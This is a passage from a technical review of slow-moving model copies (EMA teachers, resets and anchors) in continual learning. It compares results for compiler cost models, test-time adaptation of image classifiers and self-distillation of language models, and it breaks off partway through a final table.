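To see how much the starting point matters, suppose one weight has to move from 0, its value for the old chip, to 1, the right value for the new one, and each round of training covers half the remaining distance.

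| Where each round of training begins | Live weight after 1 round | After 20 rounds | After 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous live model | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The slow copy, β = 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| The starting model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the first 20 rounds, restarting from the slow copy is almost the same as restarting from the original pretrained model. The example understates progress in the later rounds, because by then MoA-Pruner trains on hundreds of timings and each round can probably cover more than half the distance.

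Suppose the starting value of 0 was right, and the first 20 rounds of data wrongly pulled the weight toward 1. By then the error is 1.00 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.55 for the restarted live model, and 0.10 for the slow copy. One round of training on good data would then leave an error of 0.50 if it started from the ordinary fine-tuned model, and 0.05 if it started from the slow copy. The restart therefore does little for predictions made during the bad rounds. It mainly helps afterwards, because training no longer starts from the damaged weights.

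The damaging data remain, however. MoA-Pruner trains on all its timings, so in round 21 it uses ten new ones and 200 old ones. If the only problem with the old timings is that there were too few, keeping them does no harm, and the restart lets the model learn afresh from a larger set. Nikishin and colleagues did something similar when they reset their agents' networks but kept the stored experience. If the old timings are biased, the retrained model relearns the bias until newer data outnumber them or the engineer reduces their weight.

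Restarting also takes more computing time, because the live model has to relearn the new chip in every round. With ten timings a round and a small cost model, relearning takes little time compared with the measurements. It would take a lot of computing time for a large language model with a growing store of data.

### What the compiler results show

Qiao and colleagues measured how long Pruner took to find programs as fast as those the older compiler Ansor found after 2,000 timings. Without the pretrained model and slow copy, Pruner's search was on average 2.5, 2.59 and 2.7 times as fast as Ansor's on three graphics processors. With them, it was 4.18 to 5.51 times as fast. Together, they appear to have made Pruner's search 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast.

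These ratios are large partly because of how a search progresses. It finds big improvements early and small ones late, so a compiler with slightly better programs can match its rival's final result long before the end. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on an A100 processor, Qiao and colleagues also published the time each system took to finish all 2,000 timings:

| System | Time for the whole search | Running time of the tuned network |
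|---|---|---|
| Ansor | 6,691 s | 1.592 ms |
| Pruner without adaptation | 5,563 s | 1.476 ms |
| Pruner with adaptation | 4,978 s | 1.457 ms |

By this measure, adaptation shortened the search by 11% and made the final network 1.3% faster. The large speedup is relevant to someone who stops as soon as the result is good enough, and the small one to someone who always runs the full search.

The comparison does not isolate the slow copy's contribution. Unlike the system without adaptation, the system with adaptation begins with a pretrained cost model, restarts from a slow copy and, according to Qiao and colleagues, trains less often. Any of these differences could account for the gain. Pretraining alone would probably help most in the early rounds, when a new model has almost no data to learn from.

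The group's tests on a TITAN V processor, in which they removed one component at a time, have the same limitation. They also give a more mixed picture of the final results:

| Network | Running time without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.828 ms | 1.782 ms |
| Inception-V3 | 3.856 ms | 3.866 ms |
| ViT | 2.489 ms | 2.432 ms |
| DeepLabV3 | 3.854 ms | 3.713 ms |
| BERT-tiny | 1.611 ms | 1.655 ms |
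| BERT-base | 4.859 ms | 4.689 ms |

Four networks ended up 2% to 4% faster with adaptation, one was practically unchanged, and BERT-tiny was almost 3% slower. The last two are exceptions to the accompanying text's claim that removing any component made tuning worse. On all six networks, removing the hand-written formula did more harm than removing adaptation.

The formula may also limit the harm a bad cost model can do. It has no learned weights, so bad timings cannot affect it. In a simulation on recorded timings from a T4 processor, the best of the 512 programs it selected was on average within about 0.5% of the best available. A badly damaged cost model can still choose poorly from such a list, but it cannot move the search to a region full of slow programs. An unstable model would do more damage in a loop without such a filter, so a slow copy might help more there than it did here.

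To isolate the effect of the slow copy, an engineer would give every version the same K80 weights, training schedule and number of timings, and vary only whether each round starts from the previous live model, the slow copy or the original weights. If starting from the original weights worked as well as starting from the slow copy, the benefit would come from restarting, and the averaging would be unnecessary. The small example above suggests that these two versions would be hard to tell apart in the first 20 rounds.

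### How far the copy moves between restarts

Restarting from an average is older than MoA-Pruner. Lookahead, an optimiser that Zhang, Lucas and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains the live weights for a few ordinary steps, typically five or ten. It then moves the slow weights a fraction α of the way toward the live weights and resets the live weights to the slow ones. This is the usual averaging rule with β = 1 − α. A common choice is α = 0.5, so the slow weights move half of the way in each cycle. In MoA-Pruner they move one per cent of the way, and a cycle is a whole round of training.

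Lookahead's slow weights keep up with training, so they can serve as the finished model. In the small compiler example, MoA-Pruner's slow copy has moved only 0.10 of the way to the new chip after 20 rounds, so it would rank programs almost as the K80 model would. Lookahead's rule smooths out short oscillations, but the starting model's influence fades within a few cycles. After ten cycles with α = 0.5, the starting weights make up less than 0.1% of the slow ones. The rule therefore offers little protection against several biased rounds in a row.

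Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues proposed Elastic Reset in 2023 for language models that learn from rewards, whose language often deteriorates as their reward rises. In each round, the live model trains for a while as a slow copy follows it. The live model then takes the slow copy's weights, and the slow copy goes back to the starting model, so the starting model's influence never fades. In tests on translation, film-review sentiment and technical question answering, Elastic Reset reached a better balance of reward and language quality than competing methods.

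The second reset limits the drift. Suppose each cycle moves the live weights a distance of 1 in the same direction, and the decay halves the starting model's share of the copy over a cycle. The live model goes from 0 to 1 in the first cycle and returns to 0.28. In the second cycle it reaches 1.28 and returns to 0.42. Eventually it moves from 0.56 to 1.56 and back in every cycle, whereas ordinary training would reach 10 after ten cycles.

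Limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point helps when the reward is unreliable and a longer run would only exploit it further, but it is a problem when the model has to move far. An engineer who moves a cost model permanently to a new chip would eventually want the starting model's influence to fade, as it does in MoA-Pruner. With Elastic Reset, the engineer would have to replace the starting model from time to time with an adapted version that has been checked.

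### Distilling knowledge from several chips

*TCL* protects old knowledge with a second network instead of averaged weights. Its cost model consists of two networks of the same design. One, the knowledge base, stores what the system has learned from earlier chips, and the other, the active column, learns the current chip. Their training alternates:

1. With the knowledge base frozen, the active column trains on the new chip's timings. Each of its layers also receives the output of the corresponding layer of the knowledge base, so it can reuse old features without overwriting them.
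2. With the active column frozen, the knowledge base learns to reproduce its rankings as well as the true ones. The method gives the active column's rankings less weight wherever they were inaccurate, and it penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier chips.

The target chip comes last and needs only the first of these steps. The knowledge base changes gradually, like a slow copy, but it learns from predictions, so the two networks' weights can be far apart without a barrier causing trouble.

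The paper compares this method with fine-tuning and with joint training on the source and new chips. The new chips were an Intel i7 processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, each with one related source chip and a random tenth of the available timings. The score is the running time of the best programs divided by that of the programs the model ranked first, so a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Intel i7 | RTX 3080 Ti |
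|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.838 | 0.792 |
| Joint training on both chips | 0.874 | 0.823 |
| Distillation | 0.894 | 0.843 |

On the Intel chip, the programs chosen after fine-tuning took about 19% longer than the best ones, compared with about 12% longer after distillation. A tenth of the timings still covers about 850,000 programs, so the comparison does not show that fine-tuning fails when data are scarce. The distilled system also uses two networks.

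How the developers selected the timings mattered as much as how they transferred knowledge. When they replaced random selection with a sampler that covers all types of operation and favours varied, promising programs, the score of an existing cost model on the Intel chip rose from 0.741 to 0.902. A new network design then raised it to 0.912, and distillation raised it to 0.932. Distillation may matter more than this small gain suggests, because it was added last. When the new design and distillation were already in place, better selection improved the score by only about 0.04, from 0.894 to 0.932, so good data and transferred knowledge can evidently substitute for each other to some extent.

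Adding more source chips did not always help. Adding an Intel server chip as a source raised the i7's score from 0.912 to 0.932, but adding three more chips, including one from AMD and one based on ARM's design, lowered it to 0.903, below the score with no source. The safeguards against inaccurate teaching did not prevent this, and *TCL* recommends transferring mainly between chips from one manufacturer. On the graphics processor, adding a T4 as a source raised the score from 0.853 to 0.868, and adding the K80 as well lowered it to 0.861. These differences are small, but MoA-Pruner starts from the K80's cost model and keeps returning to it, so its slow copy may be preserving some learned patterns that would be better discarded. An engineer with several pretrained models should compare them on the first representative timings before making one the slow copy.

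The offline approach is also slow. Collecting the full set of timings took the developers about 40 days on the Intel chip and more than 60 on the graphics processor, so collecting a tenth of them takes roughly four to six days. An online search needs 2,000 timings and can start immediately.

The ResNet-50 figures from Qiao and colleagues give a rough estimate of when the wait is worthwhile. They fine-tuned a version of Pruner's cost model beforehand, on about 500,000 programs from the target chip, and left it unchanged during the search. The search took 4,212 seconds and produced a network that runs in 1.469 ms, against 4,978 seconds and 1.457 ms with online adaptation. The networks were about equally fast, but the search was about 13 minutes shorter. The group reports that collecting 1.5 million programs took more than ten days. At that rate, collecting 500,000 takes over three days, so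 the time saved would make up for the collection only after about 375 searches. A company that tunes hundreds of networks for the same chip might accept that, but for a handful of networks, online adaptation takes less time overall.

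## Learning without labels from a slow teacher

An image classifier in use normally receives no labels, so a slow-moving copy of the model often acts as a teacher and supplies them. Mean Teacher also uses a slow copy this way, but it has some true labels as well. The teacher steadies training at first, but its weights come from the live model's, so the live model's mistakes eventually reach the labels.

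### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation continues to train a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. An image classifier, for example, predicts labels for a batch of images, takes a training step on the same images, and goes on to the next batch. This works only if the correct answer for a given input has not changed. A cost model could not learn how fast programs run on a new chip this way, because unlabelled programs contain no information about the chip's speed.

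A common test is CIFAR10-C, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, corrupted in 15 ways such as noise, blur and fog, with 10,000 images for each corruption. A classifier trained only on clean photographs is tested on the 15 corruptions one after another at full strength, with no signal when one changes to the next.

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, introduced a method called CoTTA for this setting. For each batch it does the following:

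1. The teacher gives every image a self-label, which is a probability for each class. If the starting model is unsure about the images, the teacher averages its labels over 32 randomly altered versions of each one.
2. The live model takes a gradient step toward those probabilities.
3. The teacher moves toward the live model by the EMA rule, usually with β = 0.999.
4. Each weight of the live model returns to its starting value with a small probability, 0.01 in these experiments.

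The teacher's predictions are used as the final output. The table shows results on CIFAR10-C as the parts are added one at a time, along with results for some simpler methods.

| What the classifier does | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 43.5% |
| Recomputes its batch normalisation averages for each batch | 20.4% |
| Trains on its own current predictions (TENT) | 20.7% |
| Trains on labels from an averaged teacher | 18.3% |
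| Also averages labels over altered images | 17.4% |
| Also restores random weights | 16.2% |

Recomputing the batch averages accounts for about 85% of the total improvement and uses no labels or gradient steps. Any method for this problem should therefore have to beat that baseline, not just the starting model.

TENT, an earlier method, trains only the scale and shift settings of the batch normalisation layers, to make the model's predictions more confident. It did better than the recomputed averages alone on the first three corruptions, but then fell behind and did not beat them overall. On a similar test with 100 classes, TENT's error had reached 90.4% by the last corruption, against 41.2% for the recomputed averages.

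Error fell from 20.7% with TENT to 18.3% with the averaged teacher, but the teacher may not explain the whole drop, because CoTTA also trains all the weights, while TENT trains only a few. Even with the teacher's better labels, Wang and colleagues saw performance deteriorate over the sequence until they added random restoration.

### How wrong labels feed back

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each change in the live weights into two parts:

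change = step that correct labels would produce + error from wrong labels

The error changes the live model, which in turn changes the teacher. The teacher's next labels are then worse, which makes the next error larger. Meanwhile, the starting model's share of the teacher, the only part these errors did not affect, shrinks toward zero.

A small example shows how the decay β affects this loop. Suppose one number measures how far the weights have moved from the starting model. Suppose also that the labels are wrong in a consistent way, so the live model always heads for a point 1 beyond the teacher, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. After a short time, both models move by about 1 − β per step, indefinitely. One pass through CIFAR10-C takes about 2,340 steps with batches of 64.

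| Teacher | Live model's distance after 1 pass | After 20 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.999 | 3.3 | 47 | 233 |
| β = 0.9999 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 24 |
| Frozen (β = 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a slower teacher, the drift takes ten times as long but does not stop. With a frozen teacher, the live model stops 1 unit beyond the starting model. The same applies when the labels push in a useful direction. A moving teacher then lets improvements accumulate, while a frozen teacher limits the live model to the first one.

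Treating the push as constant is a simplification, because in practice it depends on how many labels are wrong. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023) worked this out in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* for a classifier that sorts single numbers into two classes by comparing them with a stored mean for each. Suppose the true means are 0 and 1, and 10% of the examples labelled as class 0 really belong to class 1. The examples labelled 0 then average 0.1, so the stored mean moves from 0 to 0.1. It would stop there if the error rate stayed at 10%. But the boundary between the classes has also moved toward 1, so more examples of class 1 may get the wrong label, and the mean moves again. If the errors keep rising, the classifier ends up labelling everything as class 0, whose stored mean has become the average of all the data, and the decay affects only how fast this happens.

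Hoang and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it never predicts some class that is still present in the data. In their account, it can recover only by returning to its starting weights. They produced the wrong labels deliberately, so their analysis shows what happens when errors rise, but not how often a real classifier's errors do rise.

### Moving and frozen teachers over long runs

To find out, Sójka and colleagues compared the usual moving teacher, at β = 0.999, with one whose weights never change. They first reduced two existing methods to their training objectives. The consistency objective makes the live model's class probabilities match the teacher's. The contrastive objective pulls together the features of two altered versions of one image and pushes apart the features of different images.

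The group used three streams. The first was a single pass through ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, and the second was the same pass repeated 20 times. The third, CCC, has 7.5 million images that never repeat, and each corruption fades into the next. The figures are the live model's average accuracy.

| Objective | Teacher | ImageNet-C, 1 pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
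| None (starting model) | None | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency | Moving | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive | Moving | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive | Frozen | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The two teachers perform similarly in a single pass. The moving teacher began to cause problems after the second pass with one objective and after the third with the other. On CCC, it left both models performing far worse than they would have without adaptation.

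It is less clear how much the model learned from the frozen teacher. In the group's main experiments, with batches of 64, recomputing the batch averages without any training gave 31.4% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream and 27.3% on CCC. The frozen teacher with the consistency objective did no better, so in those experiments it helped only by keeping training from doing harm. Only the contrastive objective produced a real gain over no training.

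The same caution applies to the complete methods. The group froze the teachers in CoTTA, PETAL, AdaContrast and RoTTA. PETAL is a variant of CoTTA that restores weights according to their importance. AdaContrast combines the contrastive objective with self-labels, which it refines using similar earlier images. RoTTA trains on a store of recent images balanced across the predicted classes. ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126 contain drawings, paintings and images in other styles. The group repeated each stream 20 times, except for CCC. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the moving teacher and the second is for the frozen one.

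| Method | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Batch averages only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 / 68.3 | 52.8 / 35.4 | 50.5 / 39.5 | 45.6 / 56.0 | 8.3 / 26.3 | 42.7 / 45.1 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 / 85.4 | 18.8 / 40.4 | 26.5 / 38.1 | 61.7 / 64.4 | 2.4 / 23.6 | 38.2 / 50.4 |
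| RoTTA | 82.3 / 79.7 | 13.2 / 32.9 | 43.4 / 39.7 | 50.3 / 56.6 | 1.1 / 21.7 | 38.1 / 46.1 |
| PETAL | 56.3 / 78.8 | 36.8 / 32.3 | 40.7 / 39.8 | 58.6 / 55.4 | 13.1 / 16.3 | 41.1 / 44.5 |
| Full reset every 1,000 steps (RDumb) | 81.1 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 | 53.3 |

Freezing the teacher raised the average accuracy of all four methods. Across these runs and a second set with batches of ten images, accuracy fell at least one point below the starting model's in 21 of 40 tests with moving teachers and in three with frozen ones. Freezing therefore works as a safeguard, but it is less impressive as a way of learning. With batches of 64, only AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had a higher average than the recomputed batch averages, and the crude remedy of resetting everything every 1,000 steps had the highest average of all. With batches of ten, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had the highest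 average, 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for the resets.

The group also counted negative flips, which are images that the starting model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. The share of negative flips stayed level throughout with frozen teachers but rose in most experiments with moving teachers, including CoTTA's run on ImageNet-C, where average accuracy was still excellent.

RoTTA's moving teacher averaged 82.3% over 20 passes through CIFAR10-C here, but when Hoang and colleagues ran the same method over the same images 20 times, it ended up worse than the starting model. The most likely reason is the order of the images. In Hoang's stream, a few classes dominated each batch, as they would for a camera that watches one scene for an hour. Sójka and colleagues sorted the images by class to varying degrees and found that a frozen teacher's advantage became clearer as the stream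 became more sorted, even for RoTTA. The data in the first rounds of online fine-tuning often resemble such a sorted stream.

### How slow is slow enough?

An engineer might hope to avoid the choice by making the teacher move very slowly. Over 20 passes this often works, as the group's average accuracies for different decays show:

| Method and images | β = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | Frozen |
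|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast, CIFAR10-C | 79.0% | 79.3% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| CoTTA, CIFAR10-C | 10.5% | 14.9% | 55.9% | 68.6% | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | 1.2% | 5.4% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| CoTTA, ImageNet-C | 0.3% | 23.6% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 35.4% |

In three of the four rows some moving teacher beat the frozen one. But when Sójka and colleagues extended a CoTTA run to 100 passes, the teacher with β = 0.9999 fell clearly below the frozen teacher it had led at 20. (Their main text places this run on ImageNet-C and their appendix on CIFAR10-C. The slow teacher led at 20 passes on both.)

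The reversal fits the way the moving average gradually replaces the starting model. At β = 0.9999, the starting model still makes up 79% of the teacher after one pass through CIFAR10-C, but only 0.9% after 20 and practically nothing after 100. A decay that looks safe is therefore safe only for a limited number of steps, and a deployed classifier may run for longer.

Short tests can therefore miss a collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods that use no teacher, including TENT, over 256 batches of corrupted images and found no collapse. TENT's accuracy rose slightly when a corruption came back, from 74.4% to 76.4% on one kind of noise. In the experiments by Sójka and colleagues, TENT was 77.8% accurate over one pass of CIFAR10-C but averaged 20.1% over 20 passes (about 47,000 batches).

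### The case for a moving teacher

Freezing the teacher lowers accuracy, mainly for CoTTA. In a single pass through CIFAR10-C, CoTTA was 82.2% accurate with its moving teacher and 68.6% with a frozen one, below the 79.2% from recomputing batch averages alone. On ImageNet-C, it was still 17 points more accurate with the moving teacher after 20 passes. A classifier that runs for a day and then restarts from its original weights may not run long enough for the moving teacher to fail.

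Moving teachers do particularly well when conditions worsen gradually. In *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022) let each corruption grow from mild to severe and fade again. CoTTA's error on the most severely corrupted ImageNet-C images was 43.1%, against 62.7% when every corruption arrived at full strength. The teacher labels mildly corrupted images mostly correctly, so it can improve on those before the harder ones arrive. Part of the difference may come from longer training, since each corruption now had nine stages instead of one. But more training did not help TENT on a dataset with 100 classes, where its error rose from 60.9% to 75.9%.

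Döbler and colleagues also improved the loss that trains the live model to match the teacher. With the usual loss, the gradient is zero whenever the two models give an image the same probabilities, so the live model learns nothing from that image. They added a second term that makes the live model more confident even in those cases. Together with other changes, including a short warm-up on the original training data, this lowered the error on CIFAR10-C to 14.5%. Replaying labelled images from the original training set lowered it to 13.9%, and even 1% of those images helped. An engineer who has kept the old data can therefore train on some labels that don't depend on the model's own predictions.

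Newer methods still use moving teachers. *MoASE++* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a moving teacher with random restoration and added modules that handle shape and texture separately. With a different kind of network from the one in the CoTTA experiments, its error on CIFAR10-C was 13.7%, compared with 24.6% for CoTTA and 28.2% for the starting model. In the longest test, which repeated a set of street scenes five times, performance did not decline in the later repetitions. This is reassuring for short deployments, but performance could still decline over 20 or 100 repetitions.

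The learning rate matters as much as the decay, because it sets how far each wrong label can move the live model. Sójka and colleagues tested CoTTA on labeling every pixel in simulated street scenes that turn from day to night, and scored how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. Over 20 repetitions, CoTTA scored 50.9 at its usual learning rate, below the starting model's 58.4. Freezing the teacher raised the score to 60.8. At a hundredth of the usual rate, CoTTA scored 61.5 with the moving teacher and 61.7 with the frozen one.

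### What a frozen teacher cannot pass on

A live model trained to match a frozen teacher can outperform it, and did in nearly all the long experiments. On ImageNet-C, the frozen teacher has the starting weights, which are 31.4% accurate with recomputed batch averages, while the live model with the contrastive objective averaged 36.9%. The two models receive different versions of each image, so the live model has to learn features that survive the alterations, which the teacher never had to do.

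The improvement ends there, though, because the quality of the fixed teacher's labels stays the same however much the live model learns. This explains CoTTA's large loss on ImageNet-C, where the moving teacher had been improving and giving the live model better labels.

One compromise is to let the teacher update for a while and then freeze it. Sójka and colleagues froze CoTTA's teacher after the first of 20 passes. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 45.0%, compared with 35.4% when the teacher was frozen from the start and 52.8% when it kept updating. On DomainNet-126, freezing after the first pass instead of from the start lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%, because the teacher had already got worse by then. The right moment to freeze depends on whether the teacher is improving, and unlabelled images alone are not enough to tell.

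Hoang and colleagues' method slows the teacher down automatically. It measures how far each class's features have moved from those of the original training data, and the greater the distance, the less the live model's weights change the teacher's. In the comparison by Sójka and colleagues, the method reached 83.7% accuracy on the 20-fold CIFAR10-C stream. On CCC it reached only 13.4%, worse than the starting model.

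Random restoration permanently preserves some of the starting model's influence, which an average cannot do. If training pushes a weight by d at every step and the weight returns to its starting value with probability p, its average displacement levels off at d × (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.01, that is 99 steps' worth of movement, however long the run. Whether that distance is safe depends on the size of the steps. On the 20-fold CIFAR10-C stream, CoTTA with p = 0.01 was 53.7% accurate, still below the starting model. Raising p to 0.1 increased accuracy to 73.1%, but on DomainNet-126, p = 0.1 gave 26.9%, against 54.5% without restoration.

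Restoration seems to have been decisive in a study of text. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model that answers questions about a passage as the questions changed in source, language and kind of noise. The starting model gave exactly the right answer 54.2% of the time. With a plain moving teacher, this fell to 40.7%. Adjusting the teacher's speed to the size of each shift and filtering out unreliable labels raised it to 47.6%. Adding restoration of random teacher weights raised it to 55.9%, less than two points above the starting model. The group added the parts in that order and did not test restoration alone.

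Resets can also be selective. RDumb's full resets discard everything the model has learned, so accuracy drops after each one until the model relearns it. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) resets only when the model's predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and includes more layers the further concentration rises above that average. On the hardest version of CCC, this improved on the best earlier method by 44%. Concentration is a less reliable sign of damage in the first rounds, when the images themselves may come from only a few classes and correct predictions could also trigger a reset.

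## Slow teachers and anchors for language models

An image classifier and its slow teacher receive the same image, so the teacher can only give better labels if its weights are better. A language model's answers also depend on its prompt, so a copy that has the solution in its prompt can teach one that does not. Several recent methods use a slow copy as this kind of teacher. Slow copies also serve as anchors when a language model learns from rewards. An anchor only limits how far the live model moves from it, rather than supplying outputs to match as a teacher does.

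### A teacher that has seen a demonstration

The usual way to teach a language model from examples is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the example answers word for word. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose an alternative called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). Each training step works as follows:

1. The live model answers a question without help.
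2. The teacher, a slow copy of the same model, receives the question together with an expert's answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. It writes nothing. Instead, it reads the live model's answer and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).
3. The live model takes a gradient step toward those probabilities.
4. The teacher moves toward the live model by the EMA rule, with β between 0.95 and 0.99.

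SDFT only works if the model can learn from an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, chose the right software tool for a request 42% of the time without a demonstration and every time with one. A version with three billion weights was a poor teacher. On science questions, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning with that version, but it was four points ahead with seven billion weights and seven points ahead with 14 billion.

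SDFT is an on-policy method because the live model writes the answers it trains on. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, since the answers come from elsewhere. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several 2025 studies in which on-policy reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The studies differ on the cause. One attributes the result to the on-policy data, and another to the reward-guided updates rather than any explicit penalty on change. According to a third, on-policy learning tends to solve a new task in a way that keeps the model close to where it started.

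That third explanation measures closeness by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of

log(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style 30% of the time and correctly in an expert's style 10% of the time. The table shows three ways to make it always answer correctly.

| What the model learns from | Correct, own style | Correct, expert's style | KL divergence from the starting model |
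|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for any correct answer | 75% | 25% | 0.92 nats |
| A teacher that has seen the expert's answer | 50% | 50% | 1.06 nats |
| Imitation of the expert | 0% | 100% | 2.30 nats |

The first row is the smallest change that removes all the errors, because it scales up both kinds of correct answer equally. Wang and colleagues proved that if the teacher favours some correct answers more than the starting model did, its target is always further from the starting model than this minimum. In the example, it is 0.14 nats further. Self-distillation should therefore preserve more than imitation does, but less than an ideal reward-based method. On the tool-use task, the teacher's answers were 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

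### What the model retained

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks separately, then tested it on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and following instructions. Before training, the model averaged 65.5% on these benchmarks.

| New task | Accuracy before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After SDFT | Older benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning | Older benchmarks after SDFT |
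|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned more and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning on all three tasks. After SDFT on science questions, accuracy at following instructions still fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, a substantial loss that the averages don't show, but supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 35.3%. When one model was trained on the three tasks in turn, SDFT kept the earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning lost each one soon after moving to the next. SDFT took about four times as long to run as supervised fine-tuning.

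The informed teacher explains only part of these results, because the live model also has to make its own mistakes for the teacher to correct. When the group instead trained the live model on answers the teacher had written in advance, it learned less than with SDFT.

The group also compared three sets of weights for the teacher. Training with the frozen starting weights was stable but gave lower final accuracy, because the teacher never incorporated what the live model had learned. Training with the live model's current weights diverged, as small random changes in the probabilities fed back through the teacher and grew. The slow copy avoided both problems and gave the best results.

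It did so while keeping little of the starting model's weights. The medical task has about 20,000 examples, which makes at least 312 steps per pass at the largest batch size the group tried. At β = 0.99, the starting weights make up at most about 4% of the teacher by the end of the first pass. The retention must therefore come mainly from training on the model's own answers and from the teacher's closeness to the live model.

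A slow copy also doesn't protect against a bad demonstration, because a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt affects its probabilities at once. Errors in the teacher's weights, by contrast, build up gradually, at a speed that depends on β. The experiments used demonstrations from experts or stronger models, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy ones to future work. An engineer whose first examples may be wrong should check them before showing them to a teacher.

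### A fresh teacher or a steady one

Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which Hübotter and colleagues introduced in 2026, is similar to SDFT but needs no expert. The teacher receives feedback on the model's attempts, or a correct solution that the model found earlier. Wang and colleagues tested SDPO mainly on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. They trained it for 50 steps on maths, tool use or science, with teachers that updated at different speeds, and measured its average accuracy over six tests, which was 63% before training.

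| Teacher's decay β | Starting model's share after 50 steps | Score after maths training | After tool-use training | After science training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 100% | 69% | 68% | 68% |
| 0.995 | 78% | 69% | 65% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 61% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| 0.98 | 36% | 68% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 8% | 64% | 67% | 67% |

No single decay value was best for every task, and most of the differences were small. The fastest teacher clearly failed in maths training, where it left the model with 34.4% accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, compared with 56.4% for the frozen teacher. With the two fastest teachers, the live model's outputs became more random late in training and its disagreement with the teacher grew. With the frozen teacher, that disagreement kept shrinking, so the live model had less and less to learn.

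A fast average has weights that are recent and that change at every step. To separate these two properties, Wang and colleagues refreshed the teacher every ten steps and froze it in between. A full refresh copies the live model's weights into the teacher, and a partial refresh moves the teacher 40% of the way towards them, about as far as an average with β = 0.95 moves in ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The scores below are for maths training only and are averaged over five tests instead of six.

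| Teacher | Average score | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.4% | 32.7% |
| Frozen throughout | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| Moves 5% of the way at every step | 65.3% | 34.4% |
| Moves 40% of the way every ten steps | 71.8% | 55.0% |
| Moves all the way every ten steps | 72.9% | 57.5% |

The third and fourth teachers contain nearly the same share of the starting model at the end, yet one did serious damage and the other did none. The harm therefore came from changing the teacher at every step rather than from its recent weights. The simple model of drift in image classifiers, in which consistently wrong labels push the weights in one direction, would not have predicted this. After 50 steps, it gives nearly equal distances for the continuous average (2.2) and the partial refresh (2.1), and the largest distance (3.3) for the full refresh, which did best. Short-lived fluctuations evidently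 harm SDPO more than steady drift does, and a teacher frozen for ten steps cannot pass them back to the live model immediately.

The full refresh beat the frozen teacher by only one point, and 50 steps allow only a few refreshes. Each refresh also copies every lasting error in the live model into the teacher. An engineer who uses this method should test the live model before each refresh and skip the refresh if the model has got worse. A continuous average has no natural points at which to run this test.

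### Several tasks in a row

Wang and colleagues then trained the model on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn. They compared SDPO with GRPO, a common form of on-policy reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to each question, gives each answer a single reward, and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. SDPO instead has a target for every token. The scores are averages over ten tests.

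| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, frozen teacher | SDPO, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Maths | 64.5% | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Science | 66.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Tool use | 69.1% | 59.0% | 0.05% |
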